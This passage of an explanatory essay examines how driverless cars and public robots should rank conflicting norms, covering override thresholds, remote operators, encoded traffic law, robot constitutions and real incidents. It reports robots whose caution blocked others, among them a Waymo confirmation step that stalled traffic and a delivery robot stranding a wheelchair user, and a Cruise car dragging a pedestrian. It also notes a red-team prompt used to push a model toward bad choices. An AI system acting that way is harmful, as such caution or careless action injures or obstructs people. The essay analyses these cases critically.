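| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | None | 0 | Lane-keeping 1 |

Gentle slowing has the worst expected score because it makes somebody ten times as likely to step out but reduces the impact speed only from 15 to 13.2 metres per second. It would beat holding speed only if it raised the chance of a collision by less than 29% (225 ÷ 175 = 1.29). Hard braking leads even more people to step out, 2% in all, but the car stops before it reaches them.

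The best option depends on how the designers measure the risk of a collision and how much of it they tolerate.

| Measure of collision risk | Threshold | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | Brake hard, or move sideways |
| Expected value | 0.5 | Hold speed |
| Value at risk at 99.9% | 0 | Hold speed |
| Worst case | 0 | Brake hard, or move sideways |
| Worst case | 200 | Slow gently, or move sideways |

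Where the table gives two options, the result depends on the lane-keeping threshold. If the threshold is below 1 metre, moving sideways counts as a violation and the other option ranks higher. If it is 1 metre or more, moving sideways violates nothing and ranks higher. In the two rows where the car holds its speed, the higher threshold makes holding speed and moving sideways tie.

Gentle slowing is the best option only under a strange policy, such as a worst-case threshold of 200, which allows hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15. Few designers would want to defend that to a regulator. With expected values, gentle slowing is never the best option, because any threshold high enough to allow it also allows holding speed, which is better for traffic flow.

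The result for hard braking depends on the brakes responding instantly, because a car braking at 4.5 metres per second squared needs the full 25 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond, the car reaches the pedestrians at about 5.2 metres per second. The collision score is then 27, and a 2% chance of collision gives an expected score of 0.54. That is worse than holding speed, although the worst case is far better (27 against 225). A designer who cares mainly about deaths would still prefer to brake, since people are much more likely to survive a collision at 5 metres per second than at 15. Squaring the speed may not give enough weight to that difference.

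Value at risk is a poor measure for collisions. At 99.9% it gives holding speed a score of zero, because the car avoids a collision in exactly 99.9% of cases. The score would still be zero if the car were going twice as fast. Conditional value at risk includes the severity of the rare collisions, and at the same level it gives holding speed the full 225.

Huemer's objection about adding risks also applies here. A 0.1% chance of hitting somebody may look small for one manoeuvre, but a car that took it 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one person. The probabilities in the example are only illustrative, and real ones would have to be far lower. Designers should therefore divide the total risk they would accept from the fleet in a year by the number of such manoeuvres. Fixing each manoeuvre's share in advance also avoids the odd result that a car which took many risks in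 January has to drive more cautiously in December.

A threshold also makes the car treat all collision risks below it as equal, so the car could choose a path ten times as dangerous as another for a slightly smoother ride. One remedy is to add a rule at the bottom of the rulebook to choose the path with the lower collision risk when everything else is equal. Lowering the threshold would help more, because the car would still consider comfort before applying the bottom rule.

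Wongpiromsarn proves that the method never produces a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a rejected path scored better on one rule, the chosen path must have scored better on another rule that is not lower in priority. An investigator can therefore trace why the car rejected a path that scored better on a given rule. Finding the best of all possible paths is harder, because existing algorithms work only with expected values and with scores that add up along the path. Wongpiromsarn expects the method to be most useful for comparing a few candidate paths that other planners have produced.

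### The Romanian swerve

According to a footnote in Wongpiromsarn's paper, the example was inspired by an accident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. People online retold the accident as a story about a machine choosing whom to endanger.

Παλληκάρης, in *Δείτε την απίστευτη στιγμή που Tesla επιλέγει να τρακάρει με άλλο όχημα*, a report for the Greek site Zougla, describes a pedestrian in Brașov who tripped on the pavement in October 2024 and fell in front of a Tesla Model S. The car missed him by centimetres and hit an Audi. The pedestrian and the woman driving the Tesla were unhurt, but the Audi's driver went to hospital with head and hand injuries. At the time of the report, nobody had established whether the woman or the software had steered the Tesla.

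Other outlets were less careful. Газета.Ru's *В Румынии автопилот Tesla спас пешехода, рискнув жизнью водителя* (2024) credited Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, with saving the pedestrian, as did in.gr's *Tesla έπεσε σε διερχόμενο όχημα για να σώσει πεζό* (2024), which also called the car a Model 3. Neither report gives evidence that Autopilot was on.

The evidence against it is also weak, but suggests that the driver steered the car. Users of the social network X wrote in a note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that Romania did not permit Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, and that the driver's husband reportedly praised her quick reflexes. Capital's *Tesla face presiuni pentru aprobarea Full Self-Driving în UE*, a Romanian article from October 2026 that relays Reuters, describes an approval in the Netherlands as the system's breakthrough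 in Europe, with a European Union vote still to come. Full Self-Driving therefore probably did not steer the car, though this does not rule out Autopilot. The accident should not count as an example of a machine's override.

The four rules in the pedestrian example cover pedestrians, lane-keeping, traffic flow and comfort, but not collisions with other vehicles. Moving 1 metre sideways therefore looks safe, though on a two-lane road it may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. If another car were approaching, a proper rulebook would have to include the risk to the other driver, and the duty-of-care policy of D'Amato and colleagues would forbid the swerve.

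### How often would an override be warranted?

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a real emergency, one that warrants an override, occurs in 1 of every 100,000 situations in which the car checks for one. The detector catches 99% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other situations. In ten million situations:

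- 100 are real emergencies, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are not, and the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms.
- Of the 10,099 or so alarms, 99 are genuine, which is about 1%.

If the car crossed the double line at every alarm, it would make about a hundred unwarranted crossings for every warranted one. Catching the last 1% of emergencies would barely improve this ratio, while reducing false alarms would improve it far more. If false alarms occurred in 1 of 100,000 ordinary situations, about half the crossings would be warranted, and at 1 in ten million, 99% would be.

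A second sensor can provide much of that improvement if its errors are unrelated to the first's. If the car crosses only when a camera and a radar both raise the alarm, and each is as accurate as the original detector, both would respond to about 98 real emergencies and 10 false ones. About 91% of overrides would then be warranted, though the car would miss one more emergency. But the errors may well be related, since the same piece of debris can trigger a false alarm in both sensors. If one in ten of the camera's false alarms also set off the radar, there would be 1,000 false overrides, and only about 9% of all overrides would be warranted.

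Makers may also struggle to measure these rates. At this frequency, a fleet would have to go through ten million situations to meet a hundred real emergencies, and somebody would still have to decide which alarms had been genuine. In January 2026, a Tesla owner thanked Full Self-Driving for saving his life when it veered left off a highway in South Carolina after the car in front braked. Futurism's *Wheel Cool* judged the manoeuvre pointless based on the video, because the Tesla did not seem to be in danger of hitting anything. Once a car has swerved, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed in its lane. The maker would have to reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings and simulate the alternative, since a passenger's belief that the car saved him is weak evidence.

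### How much evidence should an override require?

A 1% chance that an alarm is genuine can still be enough. Let H be the harm that the override would avert in a real emergency, C the average harm that the override itself risks, and p the probability that the emergency is real. If the override always works, it reduces expected harm when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

Suppose hitting the timber counts as 1,000 units of harm. If the car's sensors show that the opposite lane is clear for a long way, crossing might carry an average harm of 1 unit. The car should then cross whenever the timber is more than 0.1% likely to be real, and the 1% alarm is ten times that threshold. If a bend hides the opposite lane and crossing carries an average harm of 100 units, the car should cross only when the timber is more than 10% likely to be real, so the 1% alarm is far too weak to justify crossing.

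C should include more than the danger of that one crossing, because other drivers become less sure where a fleet's cars will go if those cars often cross double lines for no visible reason. The legal defense of necessity also usually requires a reasonable belief that the danger is real, and a maker would struggle to claim one for an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100. It seems right to require considerably more evidence for breaking a posted rule than the calculation alone does. Whoever approves the exception should decide how much more, but the requirement should rise with the harm that a mistaken override could cause.

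Whether an action can be reversed also matters. A car that slows down can speed up again if the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag, but it cannot undo the damage from mounting a kerb at speed. It can therefore take reversible steps on weak evidence and use them to collect better evidence. At the first sign of something in the lane, it could slow down and check its rear cameras for anyone following closely. It would cross the line only if the obstacle still looked solid and braking could no longer avoid it.

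Waiting for better evidence uses up distance, however. In October 2026, a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a California freeway at about half past two in the morning. According to the police statement in NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man On California*, the car braked and steered left before its right front side hit him. It was travelling at 112 kilometres per hour, a speed at which half a second spent confirming an alarm takes the car more than 15 metres closer. The statement does not establish whether an earlier reaction would have saved the man, but it shows that a car can choose a sensible manoeuvre and still run out of room. On roads where the sensors cannot confirm an obstacle in time, driving more slowly from the start is the better precaution.

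The patrol robot has more time. The voice behind the door might belong to a trapped person, a television, or a thief who wants the door open. The robot can knock and ask what is wrong, which breaks no rule and might reveal the answer in a few seconds. Opening the door is usually reversible, unless there is smoke on the other side or somebody slips through. But if people learn that the robot opens doors for anyone who calls for help, false calls will become more common. A call will then be weaker evidence of a real emergency than it was in testing, and the designers would have to revise their estimates after deployment.

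### Slowing and stopping

Slowing is the natural response to uncertainty because it reduces the energy of any collision and gives the car more time to detect hazards. The car should slow early, or firmly enough to be able to stop. In the pedestrian example, gentle slowing did badly only because people might take it as an invitation to cross and the car was already 25 metres away. A car that begins slowing from 100 metres can be down to a safe speed by the time anyone steps out.

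A stationary car can hardly run into anyone, and engineers can test a stop more thoroughly than an improvised manoeuvre. Stopping also gives a person time to help. These are good reasons to make the minimal-risk condition the default when the car has lost a sensor or cannot interpret the scene.

But a stopped vehicle can be hit by others. UA.News' *Tesla in FSD mode fatally hits 71-year-old pedestrian in California* mentions another crash a week earlier on the same freeway, in which a Tesla ran into a police car that had stopped at the scene of an accident. The driver said he had fallen asleep, with Full Self-Driving on. If a driver-assistance system and an inattentive human can both miss a police car, they can also miss a driverless car stopped in the middle lane.

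Where the car stops therefore matters a great deal. The OECD incident summary *Tesla's AI Self-Driving System Prevents Accident After Driver Passes Out* (2026) describes a Cybertruck whose owner lost consciousness on a freeway. The car slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled over. An AI system wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the cars do this, but the manoeuvre is the right one. Pulling over may mean entering a hard shoulder closed to ordinary traffic, but this small breach is easier to justify than stopping in a live lane.

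A car that has just hit somebody should not even pull over if the person may be underneath it, because moving can make a survivable injury worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. In other places, such as on a level crossing or across the exit of a fire station, stopping on the spot is dangerous. Designers should therefore treat a stop as one option among several and score its risk under the collision rule. Calling a stop a "minimal-risk condition" can mislead, because it suggests that somebody has already compared its risk with that of the other options.

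### Asking a remote operator

A remote operator can recognise things the machine's software does not, such as that a man waving his arms is a road worker, or that the voice behind the patrol robot's door comes from a television. She can also take responsibility for departing from a posted rule, which is why the German procedure requires a person to approve it. Asking her carries little risk if the car is already stopped somewhere safe.

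A remote operator cannot answer in time in a fast emergency. She also sees only what the cameras send her, so she may miss a hidden cyclist that the software missed too.

False alarms make her job harder. With the detector described above, ten million situations would produce about 10,100 requests, of which 99 would be real emergencies. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take her and her colleagues 84 hours. After a few dozen false alarms in a row, people tend to stop looking carefully, and an operator who approves requests out of habit only adds delay. If most of her requests are false alarms, the maker should improve the detector before hiring more operators.

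Requests also tend to arrive together. If 200 cars meet the same unfamiliar situation at once and 10 operators each take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits ten minutes for its answer. Waymo's robotaxis had this kind of trouble when San Francisco lost power in December 2025 and the traffic lights went dark. A maker should therefore decide in advance what its machines will do when nobody answers. A car stuck behind an unloading truck can wait, but one blocking an ambulance needs permission to make some slow manoeuvre on its own, such as creeping onto a clear verge.

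The patrol robot should call a guard as soon as it hears the voice and keep talking to the caller while it waits. It should open the door if no guard answers within, say, 20 seconds, the caller describes a serious injury, and the robot detects neither heat nor smoke. Somebody may have tricked it, and the owner can reduce that risk by having the robot film the doorway and stand where it can block the way in.

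## Who decides which norms a machine follows and which come first?

The patrol robot waits 20 seconds for a guard before it opens the door. Somebody has to choose that delay and decide that a call for help can override a sign. The maker, the building's owner, a legislature and the people who use the building all have some claim to make these choices, and they would probably choose differently.

### Turning legal text into numbers

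Traffic law is the obvious place to start, because elected bodies made it and it already binds everyone on the road. But much of it is too vague for software. Many American states forbid drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed, traffic and road conditions. A car's software needs a minimum distance in metres, so an engineer must choose one.

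Several following distances are defensible for a car travelling at 20 metres per second. On a dry road, the UK Highway Code's two-second gap comes to 40 metres, its table of typical stopping distances implies about 44, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives 56.5 under the assumptions used earlier. On a wet road, the Code doubles the two-second gap, to 80 metres. A court might accept any of these as reasonable and prudent, but it would decide only after a crash. The longest gap is not necessarily the safest, because other drivers move into it and the car then has to brake.

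Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, wrote their reading of the Highway Code down as a formula:

required distance = base stopping distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle)

Each term in the brackets is a multiplier for the conditions. Suppose the base distance is 44 metres, and the multipliers are 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog. The formula uses only the largest multiplier, so the required distance in rain and fog is 88 metres, the same as in rain alone. Multiplying them together would give 132 metres. Fog probably still matters when the road is wet, but the Highway Code does not settle which method is right. Whoever picks the method is therefore interpreting the law for every car that runs the software.

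### Deriving requirements from a whole traffic code

Engineers who encode a traffic code by hand have to redo part of the work whenever the law changes or the car enters another country. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to do most of it, in four steps:

1. They arranged the features of traffic scenes, such as road layout, signs, weather and other people's movements, in a tree of 227 labels.
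2. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions. A language model then attached labels to each provision to show when it applies.
3. When the car meets a scene, the software labels it in the same way and retrieves every provision whose labels are all present.
4. The language model turns those provisions into a list of things the car must do and a list of things it must not do.

Mistakes in the second step are easy to overlook. A superfluous label adds a condition to the provision, so the car will sometimes fail to retrieve it. For example, an untrained language model often linked provisions about traffic lights to intersections that the text did not mention. A car that relied on that label would miss the provision at a light halfway along a street. A missing label makes the provision apply too widely. On average, Jian and colleagues' method found 95% of the correct labels,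 and 76% of the labels it attached were correct. The best alternative they tried found 93%, but only 40% of its labels were correct.

The final requirements were scored mainly by how many words they shared with requirements that people had written. The scores were 0.73 out of 1 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice those of the best alternatives. This is a weak test of legal accuracy, because a requirement can say "left" instead of "right" and still match the correct one in every other word. The unaided language model did well on questions from the driving-licence exam but badly on deriving requirements for actual scenes.

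The method also has no list for permissions. An exception that lets drivers cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle is neither a duty nor a prohibition, so a car could be given the ban without the exception. Jian and colleagues accept that future systems will need more flexible ways to justify temporarily departing from a rule when safety is at stake.

They also used the method to monitor 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around them, and a device in the boot compared their movements with the law. Of the 20 systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. More than half failed to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings.

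These figures are less alarming than they look, because the organisers designed the 15 test scenes to provoke violations. The percentages show how many systems broke a rule, but not how often each one did. They also don't distinguish a car that crossed a line to avoid a collision from one that ignored the line. A regulator using such a monitor would need it to record the danger around the car along with each violation, because otherwise the swerve round the timber would look the same as careless driving.

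### Training a driving model on the Highway Code

A car can learn to satisfy requirements in training rather than consult a list of them on the road. The model built by Dagda and colleagues takes a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and produces throttle and steering commands. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. It then proposed four actions for each scene, and a program predicted where each would take the car. The program added 1 point for every applicable rule the action obeyed and subtracted 1 point for every rule it broke. It also penalised actions that strayed far from the demonstrated driving.

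The program checked for a safe speed for the conditions, a safe following distance, and priority for pedestrians and cyclists at certain crossings and junctions. After imitation alone, the model's overall pass rate was 92.9%, but it never slowed as required when it had to give way to a pedestrian. After rule training, the best version passed 97.6% and never broke the priority rule in the test samples. On icy roads, compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance improved by only two to four percentage points, probably because it depends on what the car ahead does next.

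The tests used about 3,600 recorded images from the simulator, so the model never drove a whole route, where its earlier choices would have affected what it faced later. A driver can also satisfy all three rules mostly by slowing down. The best version braked more and accelerated less than the other two trained versions, and no rule penalised obstructing traffic.

The scoring also ranks the rules implicitly, by giving them equal weight. The program averages the points over the applicable rules and adds a bonus of up to 0.05. If three rules apply, an action that obeys them all scores 1.05 and an action that breaks one scores about 0.37, before the penalty for straying from the demonstrations. The lower score is the same whether the car follows a lorry slightly too closely or fails to slow for a child on a zebra crossing. Few legislators would choose to weight those two violations equally.

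### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues want legislators to make such choices openly. They propose an ethical goal function, a formula that scores each course of action by what a society values. The car would predict the results of its options and take the highest-scoring one. An international body, such as the United Nations forum on road safety, would set the general form of the function. Each country's transport ministry would fill in the values, and an elected minister would be accountable for them.

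The public would take part before the legislature voted, and people could watch or experience the effects of a proposed function in simulation. Cars would switch functions when they crossed a border. Makers could still compete on comfort or a sporty feel within the function's limits, but owners could not alter the function. If crashes showed that the cars behaved in ways the public would not accept, the government would revise the values.

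Besides outcomes, the score can take into account who acted, what kind of act it was and how it appears to others. Such a function could therefore score an injury the car causes as worse than one it fails to prevent.

Reed and colleagues doubt that cars should use the function only in emergencies, because someone would then have to describe the emergencies in advance. This is a fair point, but running the function all the time is also dangerous, because the car could weigh the speed limit against other goals on every trip. The function would therefore have to rank the limit above travel time.

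The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write the function. In 2021 Reed and colleagues acknowledged that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not provided one. They thought automated vehicles on mixed public roads would remain unrealistic without it or a complete overhaul of the traffic rules. That prediction has held up poorly. Waymo reported more than 14 million robotaxi trips in 2025, according to Jian and colleagues, and its cars drive by priorities that the company set. Later laws supply at most parts of the function. German law puts human life first, and British law calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, but neither gives a number that a car could use in its calculations.

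General principles are easy to agree on. When Reed and colleagues presented their view at a conference, everyone who answered an online poll agreed that automated systems should put safety above comfort and travel time. But a function that guides a car's decisions must also specify how small a chance of injury the car may ignore in order to get anywhere, and politicians have good reason to avoid endorsing that figure. Setting one for cars would be controversial, but British transport officials already make a similar kind of judgment when they value preventing a road death at more than £2 million to decide which road improvements to pay for.

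### Makers and passengers

Where the law does not rank the norms, the maker does, and unless it publishes its ranking, outsiders have to guess at it from the car's behaviour. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the Tesla's manoeuvre as putting the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That interpretation may be wrong, since a puddle can hide a pothole and the software may have mistaken the puddle for something solid.

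Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed in 2017 that passengers should choose whose safety a self-driving car puts first. Their "ethical knob" would have an altruistic mode that favours people outside the car, an egoistic mode that favours its passengers, and an impartial mode between them. Insurance terms would depend on the setting. The appeal is that the people who use the car take responsibility for its values, and the maker does not impose its own.

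Reed and colleagues reject the idea of a knob, partly because a pedestrian could die under one setting but survive under another. They add that the maker would still have to define what each setting does, and so would still have power over the outcome.

Letting passengers choose the setting also creates an incentive problem. Suppose that, in the rare crashes where the setting matters, the egoistic mode spares the passengers 1 unit of risk and adds 3 units for people outside. Each passenger has a reason to choose it whatever everyone else does. But passengers are pedestrians at other times. If everyone chose the egoistic mode and was equally likely to be inside or outside the car in such a crash, each person would be spared 1 unit of risk as a passenger but face 3 more as a pedestrian. Higher premiums for the egoistic mode would discourage some people from choosing it, but would also let richer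 passengers buy the right to endanger pedestrians.

A knob that let passengers accept more risk than the standard setting to protect others, but not shift risk onto them, would be easier to defend than one that allowed both. Even then, a parent who accepted more risk would also be accepting it for any children in the car.

### Asking people what the norms are

Laws may not cover how to behave in a library or a hospital corridor, so roboticists have tried asking people. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) define a norm as an instruction to act, or not to act, in a given context. For the instruction to count as a norm, enough members of a community must follow it and enough must demand that others do. By this definition, a speed limit that most drivers ignore is a law but perhaps not a norm. The definition cannot replace the law,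 because a designer who relied on it alone would build a car that drives at 80 in a 65 zone.

In one study, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a beach, a library and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or what one is not allowed to do there (prohibitions). On average, 77% of participants named the most common prescription for a scene, but fewer than one in five named the tenth most common. Prescriptions were also more specific to a place than prohibitions were. Of the 80 most common prescriptions across eight scenes, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

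A second study gave 100 people a list of candidate norms for each of four scenes and asked whether each one applied. They accepted more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to the scene and about half of those from elsewhere. They were much less discriminating with prohibitions, accepting roughly 80% of those that belonged and 70% of those that did not. People evidently agree more about what to do in a place than about what is forbidden there. This complicates the design of robots that must interpret signs, since most signs forbid something.

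Malle and colleagues would use the answers only as a starting set. A program would then propose actions to people, who would correct it, first on a screen and later in virtual reality, before anyone put a physical robot to work. This is a sensible way to find norms an engineer would overlook. However, neither study covered what to do when two norms conflict. The researchers are working on measures of how strongly people demand an act, from "suggested" to "required", and these might help. But an act that people strongly demand in ordinary circumstances does not necessarily take priority in an emergency, as in the case of the patrol robot's door.

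An exhibit in Karlsruhe did ask about conflicts. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, put up four posters in a public space for five days. On each one a social robot had to choose between two actions:

- A child runs into the road, and the robot can stop the child or tell the parents.
- An elderly shopper is struggling to find change, and the robot can help her or ask other customers to.
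- Two children are fighting at school, and the robot can separate them or call a teacher.
- Two patients urgently need care during a pandemic, and the robot can decide who goes first or wait for a doctor.

Visitors left 65 notes. Many wanted the robot to stop the child in the road at once. They were more hesitant about the fight and suggested watching, giving a verbal warning or fetching an adult, apparently because they doubted that a robot could tell fighting from play. Several thought that no machine should choose between patients, but a few proposed criteria, such as a patient's family role or contribution to society. German law forbids driverless cars to weigh people by personal characteristics, so a designer who asks the public for suggestions may receive some that a legislature has already ruled out for cars.

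Mital and colleagues could not count the visitors' choices because many people ignored the colour code for the two options. They also collected no information about who took part. The notes are useful for the reasons they contain, which resemble the case for letting the patrol robot open the door only when the evidence of danger is good, but they cannot show what proportion of people would accept this.

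### Fitting priorities to human preferences

Researchers can also show people what a car might do and infer the ranking from their choices. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and sorted them into seven groups. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders of priority, too many for anyone to inspect, but a person can understand and debate an order of seven groups. Their default order puts rules that directly protect people first, followed by rules about keeping to the right part of the road. An operator can rearrange the groups, for example to let an ambulance on duty put making progress above keeping to its own side of the road.

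The default order was compared with a public dataset in which people had judged pairs of possible paths in 92 traffic scenes. The dataset did not allow a test of progress and comfort, so the comparison used the other five groups. The fixed ranking agreed with the majority's preference in 80.9% of pairs, nearly as often as the typical individual in the dataset, who agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

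A program then adjusted the order of the groups separately for each scene, keeping the safety-critical group at the top. Agreement with people's choices rose to 86%, and trying every order of the remaining groups did not raise it further. Because the program fitted the orders to these same scenes, the 86% does not show how well they would match people's choices in new scenes.

One adjustment particularly relevant to overrides puts predictability above keeping extra distance. In a scene where several pedestrians came very close to the car, the default ranking favoured an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. Chang and colleagues suggest that future rules should distinguish violations the car causes from those that others cause. That is reasonable for clearance, where nobody has been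 hurt, and fixing the safety-critical rules at the top stops the car from using blame to decide whom to hit.

How the rules were defined also affected the results. When the researchers checked only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, the ranking's result changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points. A legislature that approved the order of the groups but left the definitions to engineers would unknowingly delegate part of the decision to them.

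Majority preferences can also be impossible to rank. Suppose three people rank the ways a car could avoid an obstacle. The first prefers crossing the line to braking, and braking to mounting the kerb. The second prefers braking, then the kerb, then crossing. The third prefers the kerb, then crossing, then braking. Two of the three prefer crossing to braking, two prefer braking to the kerb, and two prefer the kerb to crossing. No order of priority can satisfy all three majorities, so somebody with authority has to choose.

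### Norms that nobody wrote down

Some norms are too ordinary for a law and too obvious to come up in a survey. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two kinds of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. The robots mostly avoided collisions and did their work. They also did things that no considerate person would do:

- One headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue, stopped while they made room, wiggled from side to side and then went round them.
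- One stopped in the path of two groups of passengers. When they started to walk round it, it set off again, and a mother had to hurry her child past it.
- One cleaned back and forth outside a toilet, drove between a couple and their luggage, and finally halted in front of the door.

None of this broke a posted rule or injured anyone, so a robot assessed only on collisions and compliance with signs would get a perfect score. This suggests that designers of public robots need a wider set of norms. It also shows a weakness in treating a stop as the safe response. People near a stationary robot hesitate too, because they cannot tell whether it is waiting for them or has broken down.

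Brown and colleagues picked their clips to illustrate problems, so the film does not show how common such behaviour is. They point out that the delays were brief and that the airport considered the robots a success. But the cleaning staff had to rescue and redirect the robots, and small annoyances add up as the number of robots grows. Programming a robot to recognise queues would help, but it would not be enough where the use of a space changes within minutes, as when an empty gate where a robot was cleaning suddenly filled with passengers from a plane.

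Unwritten norms also determine how people apply the written ones. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) call this the spirit of a norm. People understand, for example, that a broken red light doesn't require drivers to wait forever. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot was following a rule meant to keep people safe when it stopped at a dropped kerb to wait for the traffic signal. It blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get off the crossing, leaving them stranded in the road.

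Arnold and Scheutz doubt that either longer rules or more data will capture the spirit of a norm. In their example, a plate of biscuits has a sign that says "Take One", and a literal machine could take the whole plate. Praise and blame might train it not to do that, but would not teach it the reason for the sign, which is to leave some for others. They favour systems that combine learning with explicit reasoning about norms, so that a person can ask the machine why it acted and challenge the answer.

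One objection to copying a community's norms at all, credited to Coggins and Steinert, is that existing norms can be unjust, and a robot that enforces them may hold back people who are trying to change them. For example, a patrol robot that learned from guards' past behaviour might stop some visitors more often than others. Arnold and Scheutz reply that a robot among people will affect their norms whether or not its designers thought about them, and that explicit norms are at least open to criticism. This supports writing the norms down, but it does not make the majority's norms right. The people whom a norm disadvantages should have a say before a machine adopts it.

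### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried to write down everyday norms for robots that run on language models. A robot constitution is a list of plain-language rules that the model uses to choose its actions. An early version, from January 2024, barred tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Such rules suit a robot that tidies desks in a laboratory, but a patrol robot that might have to help somebody could not use them.

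In March 2025 a team led by Pierre Sermanet published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, in which AI models wrote the constitutions. The models drew rules from real-world data and amended them to add nuance. The team also released ASIMOV, a benchmark based on images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable behaviour. With the best generated constitution, the model's answers agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one.

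A related study by the same team, which used dilemmas from science fiction, came closer to testing a conflict between an instruction and safety. When the researchers added a prompt designed to push the model towards bad choices, it agreed with human judgments 23.3% of the time without a constitution and 92.3% of the time with one. So written rules can protect a model against harmful instructions, at least when it only has to choose an answer. A robot also has to notice the danger, so a second version of ASIMOV, from September 2025, includes videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe and tests whether the model would intervene. It also tests whether models respect physical limits in their instructions.

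A disagreement rate of nearly one in six is too high for a machine that acts without supervision, though people may disagree on some of the questions too. A constitution also has the same gaps as any other list of norms, and somebody would still have to decide what the patrol robot should do about the door when there is smoke. In this method, an AI model writes the first draft of the answer from data that a company selected.

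The advantage is that the building's owner can read the rules. She could replace the rule about doors with her own and state when other norms override it. She should then test the robot at a real door, because a language model may recite a rule but still fail to apply it, as the one that passed the licence questions did.

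## What have machines in public places done, and who answers for it?

Most of the driverless cars and delivery robots that have caused trouble so far had an option that was both lawful and safe but did not take it. They did not face a hard choice, as a patrol robot that opens a door at the wrong moment does. The reasons for their failures vary, and a better ranking of norms would have helped in only a few cases.

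### The car that pulled over with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

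Cruise had programmed its cars to get out of traffic after some kinds of collision. In a recall notice for 950 vehicles the following month, it said the software had mistaken the impact for one on the side of the car. A later technical review found that a camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person. This was a perception failure rather than a norm conflict, because California requires drivers who injure someone to stop at the scene, and the woman's safety also depended on the car staying where it was.

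The instruction to pull over applied too broadly because Cruise's engineers had not allowed for a case in which any movement would be harmful. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would reveal a fault that rare. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after such a collision.

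Regulators still expect cars to clear the road when something goes wrong. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless cars in public service, requires manufacturers to describe how their cars will stop after a dangerous system failure, including by moving a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". That qualifier could allow a car to stay where it is after hitting someone.

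### Caution that blocked other people

Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo reported that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day San Francisco lost power in December 2025. At some of these junctions, the cars sent a remote operator a request to confirm what their sensors detected. So many requests arrived at once that cars waited at junctions for answers and held up the traffic behind them.

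A car that stopped at a dark junction and then took its turn would have been driving both lawfully and safely, so there was no conflict for waiting to resolve. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when it had few cars and outages were small, but the step created a hazard when hundreds of junctions went dark at once.

In 2019, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh blocked a wheelchair user at a dropped kerb. If Arnold and Scheutz are right that it was waiting for the signal, it too was being cautious. Delivery robots do not appear in the recall notices that carmakers file, so there is little to check this explanation against. Even if it is right, the robot could have obeyed the signal without blocking the woman by waiting a metre to one side. Its designers had apparently not considered that other people would need the ramp.

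Driverless cars that block emergency crews are harder to classify. Popular Science reports that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin that left four people dead and a dozen injured. According to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, the San Francisco Fire Department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones.

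Some of these cases could involve a conflict between norms. A car stopped at a red light with an ambulance behind it may be able to make room only by crossing the stop line or mounting the kerb. But a car that freezes in the middle of an empty street faces no such conflict. The press accounts do not establish how much room the cars in Austin had, so it is unclear whether they were obeying a rule too strictly or had failed to work out what to do.

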